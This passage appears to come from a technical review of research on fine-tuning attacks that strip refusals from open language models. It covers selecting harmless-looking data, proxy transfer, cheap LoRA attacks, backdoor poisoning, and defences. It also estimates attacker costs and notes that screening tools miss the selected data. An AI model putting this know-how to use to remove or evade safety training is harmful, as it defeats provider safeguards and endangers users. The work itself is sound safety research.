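A better argument for the product assumes that the gradients of individual tokens are unrelated and have a typical squared norm of σ². The mean of L such gradients then has a squared norm of about σ²/L, which is why short answers score high. Multiplying by L gives back σ², whatever the answer's length. In real text, an answer's tokens are related, so their gradients cancel less than this assumes, and the product tends to favour long answers.

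The correction did not remove all short answers. Guan and colleagues print five Dolly examples from the corrected selection. One is a trivia question with a two-word answer, and two others have bulleted lists as answers, the format that did so much damage in He and colleagues' experiments.

### Results on the 7-billion-parameter model

The main experiment fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from each ranking. The table gives harmfulness scores averaged over the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues and over three runs.

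| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 chosen by He and colleagues' gradient ranking | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 chosen by the corrected self-influence score | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The model scored 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after training on openly harmful examples. The selected examples therefore did about as much damage as openly harmful ones, while random examples did almost none. The corrected score also roughly matched He and colleagues' ranking, so an attacker would lose little by having no reference examples.

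An average of about 3.5 can make the answers sound more dangerous than they were. Of the six answers Guan and colleagues print from a model trained on their selection, three are long, repetitive lists of well-known shares or cryptocurrencies. These count as harmful because one of the 11 test categories is tailored financial advice. Another answer, about breaking into a safe, repeats the same few steps.

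The selected data also reduced the model's general ability, though less than the uncorrected selection had. The model scored 3.85 on MT-Bench with the Alpaca examples and 3.48 with the Dolly ones. Guan and colleagues' objection to training on only 100 examples therefore also applies to their own selections.

They responded by combining the selected examples with ordinary training. In one test they fine-tuned the model on their 100 selected examples and then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers. Harmfulness was still between 2.78 and 3.39, depending on the learning rate in the second round. It was between 1.62 and 2.13 when the first round used He and colleagues' selection, and 1.31 with no first round. In another test they mixed the selected examples into a larger set of ordinary Dolly data. Even when the selected examples made up 1 per cent of the mixture, the model became significantly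 more harmful than after training on random examples alone.

### Reusing the selection on other models

For the transfer tests, Guan and colleagues trained other models on the examples that Llama-2-7b-Chat had selected. They began with four models of similar size from other families or generations: Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B. Full fine-tuning made all four significantly less safe.

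That comparison is with the untouched models, but a separate test on Qwen2-7B includes a random baseline. Random examples gave a harmfulness score of 1.63, compared with 3.05 for examples selected by He and colleagues' ranking and 3.22 for those selected by the corrected self-influence score. Guan and colleagues do not specify which model they used to select the examples for this test. If it was Llama-2-7b-Chat, the selection kept most of its advantage in another model family, with a margin of 1.59 points over random data instead of about 2.4. If it was Qwen2-7B, the result shows that the score works on a second model but not whether the selection transfers between models.

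They then fine-tuned Llama-2-13b-Chat and Llama-2-70b-Chat with LoRA on the data selected using the 7B model, and report that this weakened the safety of both. Using a small proxy saves more computation when the target models are larger.

The results for these two models appear only in a chart, and neither the paper's text nor its project page gives the figures. The text also reports no result for random examples at either size. It therefore supports only the limited conclusion that someone who computes gradients on just a 7-billion-parameter model can end up with harmless data that weakens a model ten times larger. That may be enough for an attacker, but without a random baseline it is unclear how much the small model's judgement contributed.

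### What changed besides the size

Guan and colleagues used LoRA on the larger models because they ran out of memory. Their server had two 80-gigabyte GPUs, or 160 gigabytes in total. As a rule of thumb, full fine-tuning with a common optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters and 208 for 13 billion. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the weights alone take 140 gigabytes at two bytes each.

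They also trained the larger models with different settings, including a far higher learning rate and twice as many passes through the data than in their standard setup. Higher rates are normal for LoRA, so the two setups are hard to compare directly. But Guan and colleagues found that a more aggressive learning rate made the 7B model more harmful, up to a plateau. Some of the damage to the 70B model could therefore come from aggressive training on a small dataset, regardless of which examples were chosen. Training Llama-2-7b-Chat with the same LoRA settings would have separated the effect of model size from that of the settings, but they report no such run.

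The missing random baseline matters more at this size than the 7B results suggest. Random examples left Llama-2-7b-Chat about as safe as before, but ordinary data has made other large models less safe. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with LoRA on benign datasets without selecting damaging examples. In nine of 15 runs, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.1 per cent to between 13.2 and 21.9 per cent.

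*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) has similar results on the 330 requests that Guan and colleagues used. After one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, average harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 rose substantially, to 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B. These runs used far more than 100 examples, so they do not show what a random baseline for Llama-2-70b-Chat would have scored, but they make it unsafe to assume that it would have matched the untouched model.

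Chance also affects the results. Cao and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which determine things like the order of the examples. Compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. A fair comparison at 70 billion parameters would therefore need several runs with selected data and several with random data.

The length term raises a different problem. It depends on the number of tokens in an answer, and all the Llama-2 models split text into tokens in the same way. Llama-2-70b-Chat would therefore have given each example the same length score as the 7B model gave it, so the two models would agree to some extent on which examples to choose even if their gradients had nothing in common. Choosing 100 examples by answer length alone would be a useful control. Guan and colleagues tried this with short answers on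 the 7B model, but report no such test on the larger ones.

The 7B, 13B and 70B models also all belong to the Llama-2 family. Meta released them together and trained them in much the same way, so they may share weaknesses that a large model from another company would not have. Guan and colleagues compared different families at about 7 to 9 billion parameters and different sizes within Llama-2, but never changed family and size at once.

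A better test would be to fine-tune the 70B model with the same recipe on four sets of 100 examples: the 7B model's selection, the 70B model's own selection, a set matched to the 7B selection in answer length, and a random set. Comparing the 7B selection with the length-matched set would measure what the small model's gradients contribute beyond the effect of answer length. The difference between the two models' selections would measure how much an attacker loses by using the 7B model as a proxy.

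### A retest of the score, and a transfer with controls

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that retested He and colleagues' Alpaca list, came closer to such a test in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They scored Alpaca and Dolly with several methods, including the corrected self-influence score. For each method, they ranked the examples, took five groups of 1,000 at even intervals from top to bottom, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group with LoRA. If a score measures risk well, the attack success rate should fall steadily from the first group to the fifth. The table shows the rates, in per cent, for Guan and colleagues' score.

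| Model and data | Top | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 48.4 | 34.7 | 7.3 | 36.4 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 2.9 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 22.9 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 77.3 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 56.4 | 38.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 3.5 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

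The rate doesn't fall steadily in any of the six rows, and the top group did the most damage in only two. On Qwen3-8B with Alpaca, the bottom group did by far the most damage. The score made very little difference on Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model for which Guan and colleagues had reported averages of about 3.5.

This does not refute their result, because the retest used ten times as many examples and LoRA instead of full fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues found that the damage peaked at 50 to 100 selected examples and then declined as more were added. But a mild training recipe doesn't explain the low figures, because Wang and colleagues used the same recipe and number of examples on Llama-2-7b-Chat and got success rates of 43.3 per cent with Dolly and 39.3 per cent with Alpaca, using the top groups from their own score. Self-influence may pick out a few very damaging examples at the top of its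 ranking, but it's a poor guide to the rest of the dataset.

Their own score accounts for the direction of a training step, which self-influence leaves out. They fine-tune one copy of a model on openly harmful data and record how its parameters move, which gives a "danger" direction. They train another copy to prefer safe answers, which gives a "safety" direction. Each benign example's score is how closely one training step on it follows the danger direction, minus how closely it follows the safety direction. The score resembles He and colleagues' difference between harmful and safe gradients, and also requires harmful data.

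Wang and colleagues scale every step to the same length within each part of the network, so that only its direction matters. When they left out this scaling in a test on Qwen3-8B, the gap between the top and bottom groups fell from 68.7 to 12.5 percentage points, and the third group became the most damaging. This is fairly direct evidence against using gradient size to predict damage.

They then computed the scores on Qwen3-8B and used the resulting groups to fine-tune two larger models from the same family. The success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

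| Target model | Top | Second | Third | Fourth | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 55.1 | 22.2 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Each row compares groups of the same size on the same model, a comparison Guan and colleagues do not report for the 70B test. There is no purely random group, but the average of the five groups is a rough substitute. It is 20.8 per cent for the 14B model and 10.3 per cent for the 32B model. On both models, the top group did more than two and a half times as much damage as the average. The small model's scores therefore predicted which data would harm a model four times its size.

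Every group did less damage to the 32B model. The gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 48 points at 14 billion parameters to 27 at 32 billion, mainly because the top group did much less harm. Wang and colleagues give one figure per group and no spread between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The scores also carried over between models of similar size from different families. Across groups ranked with Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate on Qwen3-8B fell steadily from 42.6 to 1.6 per cent, and across groups ranked with Qwen3-8B, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.6 to 28.0 per cent.

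Wang and colleagues compute their scores on a partly trained copy of the model, chosen because its safety is especially sensitive to further change. When the most sensitive copy's scores predicted damage poorly, they sometimes switched to another copy. Choosing the copy by its results makes the method look more reliable than it would be for someone using it for the first time. They report such switches for the two Llama models but not for Qwen3-8B, so the transfer to models with 14 and 32 billion parameters doesn't depend on them.

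### Defences

Guan and colleagues' results for defences are more encouraging than their summaries of the work. In their abstract, they write that most existing defences fail against their attack, and in a summary for general readers they say the same of common defences. They tested defences only on Llama-2-7b-Chat.

LlamaGuard, GraniteGuard and WildGuard, three tools that check text for harmful content, flagged none of the 100 selected examples, although they flagged between 91 and 95 of 100 openly harmful ones.

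Adding safety examples to the training data worked better. Guan and colleagues tried between 5 and 40 examples from each of two collections, and even five reduced harmfulness. In one collection, most answers openly refuse a harmful request, and adding more examples reduced harmfulness further. The other, BeaverTails, contains many answers that are harmless but neutral in tone, which apparently do little to preserve the model's tendency to refuse. Adding more examples from it sometimes made the model slightly more harmful again.

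They found the same contrast with Lisa, a training method that alternates between steps on the user's data and steps on safety data. When the safety data came from BeaverTails, no division of the steps reliably prevented the damage. When they used a version of BeaverTails with refusals as answers, harmfulness across five divisions of the steps was 1.52, 1.24, 1.17, 1.02 and 1.01. The original model had scored 1.18, so the fine-tuned model was at least as safe in three of the five cases.

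This successful result is in an appendix, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract. Both tests used the same procedure and differed only in their safety data, so the first failure was due to the choice of data, not the method. However, the safety examples that Qi and colleagues added for GPT-3.5 Turbo prevented only part of the damage.

Guan and colleagues report only harmfulness for the Lisa runs. A model that spends much of its training on refusals may learn less of the user's task or start refusing harmless requests, and either would make a provider reluctant to use Lisa. Guan and colleagues also suggest a lower learning rate as a simple precaution. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose both Lisa and a lower learning rate, but neither would stop an attacker who has downloaded the weights and controls the training.

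It is also uncertain whether a defence that works at 7 billion parameters would work at 70 billion. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tests a different defence, pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters before fine-tuning. After training on Dolly, the pruned versions were 88 per cent less harmful than the unpruned ones for Llama-3.1-8B, 59 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B and 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. Llama belongs to a different family, but the two Qwen models differ mainly in size, and the larger one benefited little more than half as much as the smaller.

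## Low-rank fine-tuning of large models and the cost of an attack

Guan and colleagues used LoRA on the 70B model only because full fine-tuning would not fit in their server's memory. LoRA can change a layer's output along only a few directions, which might also limit the damage to refusals. But if refusals depend on only a few directions, LoRA could remove them as easily as full fine-tuning does. The evidence is clearest that LoRA reduces the resources needed for training. Neither method is consistently worse for safety, and the outcome depends on the model, the data and how well the training settings suit each method.

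### Llama-2-Chat 70B on one GPU

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) gave the best-known early demonstration on a large model in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They fine-tuned Meta's chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on machine-written harmful requests with answers that comply. The project used one GPU and cost less than $200, including data generation.

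They reduced memory use by combining LoRA with quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits. At eight bits per parameter, a 70B model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of GPU memory, and at four bits it can need as little as 35. Full fine-tuning, at the usual 16 bytes per parameter, would take 1,120 gigabytes, or fourteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. Quantization rounds parameters coarsely, which suits LoRA because the model's original parameters stay frozen. In full fine-tuning, each step changes a parameter so slightly that the rounding would often cancel the change.

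After fine-tuning, the 70B model refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench. Lermen and colleagues also wrote 783 harmful requests in seven categories, of which the original model refused 744 and the fine-tuned model refused 5. They added 103 requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data. The fine-tuned model refused 1.9 per cent of all 886 requests, which implies about 12 refusals among the 103, so the effect spread to the new subject, though not completely. The model's general ability did not fall. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

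These figures measure only refusals, not the quality of the answers. Lermen and colleagues showed that LoRA is enough to remove refusals in models of this size, but they ran no full fine-tuning for comparison, and all their data were openly harmful.

The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports removing the safety training of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one GPU for under $2.50, and that of the 8B version in five minutes for under 50 cents. The drop from $200 is partly because the earlier budget included making the data. The training produces an adapter, a file of added matrices that takes up less than 100 megabytes. Anyone with a copy of the model can add it, so only one person has to pay for the training.

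Larger models are also vulnerable. *RefusalGuard* reports attack success rates of 72 to 79 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B after LoRA training on harmful data, and a similar loss of refusals in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### Why a small update is enough

If refusals depended on most of a model's parameters, they should be hard to remove with an update as small as LoRA's. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the smallest part of Llama-2-7b-Chat they could delete to stop it refusing while leaving its other abilities intact.

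They ran the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and recorded the output of each weight matrix W. They then used a standard decomposition to find the directions that account for most of that output, and treated these as the safety directions. They did the same with ordinary instructions to find the utility directions. The two sets overlap, because a refusal also has to be grammatical English. Deleting only the most important safety direction from each matrix cut the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to 0.38.

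Wei and colleagues therefore deleted only the part of the safety output that lies outside the utility directions:

ΔW = (I − Πᵤ) Πₛ W

Πₛ keeps the part of an output that lies along the safety directions. Πᵤ does the same for the utility directions, so I − Πᵤ keeps everything else. The edited matrix is W − ΔW. Suppose an output has two entries, the only safety direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the only utility direction is (1, 0). The output (3, 4) lies entirely along the safety direction, so Πₛ leaves it unchanged. I − Πᵤ then sets the first entry to zero, giving (0, 4). Subtracting this from the original output leaves (3, 0), so only the useful entry remains.

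The rank of ΔW is at most the number of safety directions, so two thin matrices can store it exactly, as in LoRA. In one test, Wei and colleagues deleted six safety directions out of 4,096 in each matrix while protecting 96 utility directions. The model then answered 71 per cent of harmful requests, by a keyword count, and its accuracy on the general tests remained 0.58. With adversarial text added to the requests, it answered 97 per cent. So at least in this model, there is a LoRA-sized change that removes most refusals while preserving general ability.

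A defender may not be able to protect refusals by locking the parts of the model they depend on. Wei and colleagues tried this by scoring individual weights for their importance to safety and freezing the highest-scoring ones during full fine-tuning on Alpaca. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
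| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

When fine-tuning used 50 or more examples, freezing nearly half the network made no difference. Training could evidently make the model comply in other ways. Many different small changes can remove refusals, which helps an attacker who can make only a small change.

The figure in the unfrozen row is also surprisingly high for ordinary Alpaca data. He and colleagues got 13.0 per cent after training the same model on 100 random Alpaca examples, but they used a judge to score the responses. Wei and colleagues scored by keywords, which explains some of the gap, and differences in training settings may explain the rest.

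A small update can also suffice because refusals depend heavily on how an answer opens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, provide the main evidence for the "shallow alignment" that Guan and colleagues cite. Llama-2-7b-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its answers to 330 harmful requests. The researchers then made pretrained models, which had no safety training, start their answers with an apology and the words "but I cannot". This made the models look almost as safe as aligned ones. The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for the pretrained version of Llama-2-7b and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for the pretrained Gemma-7B.

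They also compared the aligned and pretrained models' probabilities at each token of a harmful answer. The probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. This is why an aligned model that has already begun a harmful answer tends to continue it.

Fine-tuning quickly undoes safety alignment. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 per cent to 22.4 per cent after two training steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The gradients and the changes in the model's probabilities were largest at the opening tokens. A small change in behaviour can require a large change in parameters, but Wei and colleagues' deletion experiments suggest that a small one can be enough here.

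Small updates can also add refusals. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that LoRA training made reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. *LSSF* (2026) restores safety to fine-tuned models by adding low-rank components extracted from a safer model. So an update's size is a poor guide to whether it will make a model safer or less safe.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) makes safety training less shallow by changing the order in which a model sees its safety examples. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, the resulting models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as models trained in the standard way. They were also more resistant when an attacker supplied the opening words of the answer, but that attack doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is a weaker test than fine-tuning.

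### The same data with both methods

Cao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on harmless instructions did more damage than LoRA. Two other studies found the reverse with different data.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) compared the two methods on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The versions trained with LoRA answered harmful requests more often, although the training data were identical and both versions were about equally helpful. The training set contained some harmful examples. After removing them, the researchers got similar results from the two methods and concluded that LoRA picks up a small amount of harmful data more readily.

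In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws, then asked it general questions. After LoRA, 3.4 per cent of its answers were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning. But when the training data were openly bad medical advice, full fine-tuning produced about 19 per cent.

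Their explanation is that when every parameter is free to change, the model can learn to write insecure code and nothing more. A small update has less capacity for that, so the easiest way to fit the examples is to strengthen the model's existing general tendency to misbehave. If this is right, restricting LoRA to a few directions is no safeguard and can make the side effects of subtly bad data worse. The effect was small, though, and Drake and Eberstadt saw it only in Qwen2.5 models. They measured general misbehaviour, not loss of refusals. LoRA was also cheaper, running on one GPU, while full fine-tuning needed eight much more powerful ones.

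All these comparisons share a weakness, because LoRA and full fine-tuning work best at different learning rates. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) shows the effect in a small model trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe. At first full fine-tuning was about 2 percentage points more accurate. With a learning rate chosen separately for each method, LoRA scored 84.45 per cent and full fine-tuning 84.07, a difference too small to matter. The experiment measured accuracy, but a poorly chosen rate could equally create or hide a difference in safety.

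An attacker will try several settings of each method to find the most harmful one, and Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did the same in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters in nine ways, including LoRA and full fine-tuning on both harmful and benign data. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that did the most harm without lowering the model's score on a general test by more than a tenth.

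Every model scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack, including five versions of Llama-3-8B that their developers had trained to resist tampering or other attacks. The strongest attack was usually "jailbreak-tuning", rather than plain LoRA or plain full fine-tuning. Jailbreak-tuning trains a model on harmful examples written like the prompts that trick models into complying. The choice of training data seems to matter more than the choice of fine-tuning method.

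Reports disagree on whether LoRA weakens safety when the training data is harmless. *SaLoRA* (2025) found that LoRA and two of its variants did so in every model tested, while models trained with SaLoRA, a modified form of LoRA designed to preserve safety, stayed about as safe as before. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) used tasks with checkable answers and found that harmfulness increased on average only in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. Two 8B models ended about as safe as they began, and a 4B Qwen model that had started out fairly unsafe became safer. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that exam questions and school mathematics mostly do less harm than general instructions. Together, these results show that LoRA's small size does not determine whether a model keeps its refusals.

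### Where LoRA makes an attack harder

The strongest evidence that LoRA can limit an attacker comes from research on backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare word. Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, tried to plant backdoors in text classifiers, so that any film review containing the trigger would get the label the attacker wanted. With one kind of trigger, full fine-tuning of Meta's OPT model succeeded 99.23 per cent of the time, while LoRA on the same data succeeded 15.51 per cent of the time.

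More poisoned examples didn't close the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The attack's success rate was close to 100 per cent for full fine-tuning with about 250 poisoned examples, but only 54.57 per cent for LoRA with 1,500. The size of the gap depended on the trigger, and LoRA's rate was 81.08 per cent when the trigger was a particular sentence structure.

A small model can make up for the weakness. Zhao and colleagues planted the backdoor in BERT, a much smaller and older model, by full fine-tuning. They then used LoRA to train the large model to imitate BERT's outputs and hidden states as well as predict the labels. The attack's success rate on OPT rose from 15.51 to 94.94 per cent, and the average over four large models rose from 35.91 to 94.39 per cent. Here the small model does much more than choose examples, but the attacker must control the large model's training throughout.

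The contrast with refusals makes sense given what the model has to learn. In Zhao and colleagues' main tests, the poisoned reviews keep their correct labels, so a model can fit the data without learning the trigger. Planting a backdoor means adding an arbitrary rule that the task does not require, whereas weakening refusals only changes how the model uses abilities it already has. The film-review result is therefore poor evidence that LoRA would protect a chat model's refusals.

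Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that attacking a larger model did not take more bad examples. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The larger models were also trained on far more ordinary text, as is normal in pretraining. The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the 13B model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

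The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger and to refuse the rest. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. They saw the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's hosted service.

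These poisoned examples taught the backdoor directly, whereas selected benign data weakens refusals as a side effect. The fine-tuning tests also did not vary model size. Still, the results weaken the assumption that a bigger model is safer because its larger training set dilutes a few bad examples. If the number of damaging examples needed stays roughly constant as models grow, the attacker's training cost rises only because each example costs more to process.

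### What a small proxy saves

The bill for an attack with selected data has two parts, scoring the dataset and training on the selection. A small proxy reduces only the first. Take as the unit one example going forwards and backwards through a 70B model. Guan and colleagues' cleaned copy of Dolly has 14,624 examples, and they trained their largest models on 100 examples for ten passes. Using the 70B model for everything would take

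14,624 + 100 × 10 = 15,624 example-passes

A 7B model does about a tenth of the arithmetic for each example. Scoring with it instead brings the total to

14,624 / 10 + 100 × 10 ≈ 2,462 example-passes

which is a little over six times cheaper. This assumes that all examples are equally long, that a scoring pass costs as much as a training pass, and that cost is proportional to the number of parameters.

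In general, with N examples to score, T training passes and a proxy that costs a fraction r of the target per example, the saving is

(N + T) / (rN + T)

Even a proxy that required no compute would reduce the total compute by a factor of only 15.6 here, because the training still has to run on the large model. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions, using a 7B proxy throughout and measuring compute in example-passes of the target model.

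| Case | Target scores the data | Proxy scores the data | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, 70B target | 15,624 | 2,462 | 6.3 times |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 examples), 70B target | 51,000 | 6,000 | 8.5 times |
| Dolly, 70B target, selected examples twice the average length | 16,624 | 3,462 | 4.8 times |
| Dolly, 13B target | 15,624 | 8,874 | 1.8 times |
| Dolly, 700B target | 15,624 | 1,146 | 13.6 times |

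The case with longer examples is realistic, since Guan and colleagues' corrected score tends to favour long answers.

The financial saving is modest. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Suppose every example is 512 tokens long, which is probably an overestimate for Dolly, and a data-centre GPU performs 125 trillion operations a second. The full 15,624 passes at 70B then take about 7.5 GPU-hours, and the version that uses the proxy takes about 1.2. *Badllama 3*'s figures imply a price of at most $3.33 an hour. At that price, the proxy cuts the bill from about $25 to $4.

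An attacker who has to experiment saves proportionally less. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each attack, and 40 training runs of 1,000 passes each would take 40,000 passes on the large model. The total would then fall by only about a quarter, from 54,624 passes to 41,462. The attacker could tune the settings on the small model too, but would then be relying on both the data and the settings to transfer to the large model.

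Memory may matter more than arithmetic. A full gradient for one example takes as much memory as the model. At two bytes per number, a 70B model and its gradient need 280 gigabytes, too much for Guan and colleagues' server. A 7B model and its gradient need 28 gigabytes and fit on one GPU. Software can reduce the memory needed for the larger model by computing the gradient in pieces, though this takes more effort. With a small proxy for scoring and quantized LoRA for training, someone with a single large GPU can carry out the whole attack on a 70B model.

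### Who gains from the proxy

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights and controls the training has little use for data selection. No one checks the data, so the attacker can train on openly harmful examples, as Lermen and colleagues did. On the newer models that Wang and colleagues tested, harmful data did far more damage than He and colleagues' selected examples. Selection would require extra work to score the examples and give a weaker result. The attacker may not even need to train if someone else has already shared an adapter.

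The situation is different when another party runs the training or supplies the model. A company that rents out computers for fine-tuning open models can inspect its customers' data, so harmless-looking data would help a customer avoid attention. Because the weights are public, the customer could score the data on a downloaded copy of the target. A small proxy would save some money and memory but would not be essential.

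Another kind of attacker might publish a dataset and wait for others to train on it. This attacker doesn't know which model those people will choose, so the selected examples have to work on many models, and transfer matters more than cost. Guan and colleagues came closest to testing this case when they mixed selected examples into ordinary data, but they ran the experiment only on Llama-2-7b-Chat.

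The proxy matters most when the target is a closed model that customers can fine-tune only through a hosted service. The attacker can't compute that model's gradients at all, so the compute the proxy saves is secondary. The fine-tuning data must also pass the provider's checks. Guan and colleagues tested their selected data with two widely used screening tools, Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, and both rated it much less harmful than a standard harmful dataset.

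But for the attack to succeed, examples that pass a filter must also weaken the model. Neither He and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues tested whether their selected examples would do this to a closed model, which may be much larger and have had different safety training. Its provider also controls the training and can mix in safety examples or test the finished model before releasing it to the customer.

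Attackers also have a cheaper alternative to data selection. *Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that ten benign examples can be enough, without ranking a dataset, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the attack successfully on small models. An attacker who can break a hosted model with ten ordinary examples does not need a proxy. To show that a proxy's choices add anything, researchers would have to fine-tune the same closed model on the proxy's top-ranked examples, on random examples and on the ten-example set, and compare the harm.

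## Do the same training examples affect small and large models alike?

A proxy can pick useful data for a larger model only if training on the same text changes both models in similar ways. The most thorough tests of this assumption come from pretraining, because developers often compare datasets on small models before they pay for a large training run. Small models rank whole datasets well but are less reliable at choosing individual examples, which is what an attacker needs.

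### Ten datasets and a range of model sizes

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) pretrained language models of 40 to 760 million parameters on each of ten collections of text. Six were ordinary, such as books or Wikipedia articles. Selection algorithms had produced the other four, including one made by running an algorithm in reverse to find the text that hurt performance most. They then measured each model's loss on six test sets and checked whether the collections that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the 760M model.

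Across the ten collections, the losses of a 57M proxy closely tracked those of the 760M model, although the proxy took 175 times less compute to train. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size, so compute grows with the square of the parameter count. The larger model has 13.3 times as many parameters (760 / 57), which implies about 177 times as much compute. An appendix gives the proxy in the same comparison 82 million parameters and 85 times less compute, so the exact gap is unclear, but it is large either way.

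The proxy didn't have to be good at a task to be informative about it. On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, small proxies did no better than random guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with the large model's. This is possible because loss can change when accuracy doesn't. Suppose better training data raise the probability of the correct answer to a four-option question from 0.10 to 0.20. If the model gives another option a higher probability, its answer is still wrong, but its loss falls from −log 0.10 = 2.30 to −log 0.20 = 1.61. Attack success rate also counts each attempt as either a success or a failure, so a proxy's probabilities might show that an example weakens refusals while the proxy still refuses every request.

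Agreement with the large model was weaker for the smallest proxy, which had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute. It still tracked the large model on four of the six test sets, but tracked it poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both ask factual questions. Even the 57-million-parameter proxy matched the large model less well on individual SQuAD questions than on individual HellaSwag questions.

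These results concern pretraining and general ability. None of the models had been trained to refuse requests, and the largest was about a tenth the size of the proxy that He and colleagues used. The ten collections were also fairly easy to rank because they differed so much, ranging from books to deliberately bad text.

### Choosing individual examples

Khaddaj and colleagues also tested the harder task of selecting text from a single pool. They used models with 125, 350 and 760 million parameters to score 80 million passages by their estimated effect on a test set, then trained a 760M model on the passages with the best scores. The text selected by each model worked much better than random text. But the benefit began to drop with the 350M proxy, which used only four times less compute than the 760M model. So although a proxy using 175 times less compute can rank ten datasets well enough,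 one using four times less may already be worse than the large model at selecting passages.

The proxy also saved less compute than the training figures alone suggest. By the paper's estimates, training the 125M proxy took about 34 times less compute than training the 760M model, but the whole selection procedure took only 6.2 times less. Nearly all of the procedure's compute went to scoring the passages, and scoring compute falls only in proportion to the model's size.

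An attacker's selection is more extreme, since Guan and colleagues kept 100 of Dolly's 14,624 remaining examples, or 0.7 per cent. A simple statistical model gives an idea of how much an imperfect proxy would lose. Suppose each example has a proxy score x and a target score y, both measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed, with correlation ρ. For an example with proxy score x, the expected target score is

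E[y | x] = ρx

The proxy's top 100 examples have an average x of about 2.8. If ρ is 0.5, their average y is about 1.4, half of what the target's own top 100 would have. Only about 11 of the proxy's 100 examples would also be in the target's top 100. The proxy's choices can therefore be far more damaging than random ones even when most of them are outside the target's top 100.

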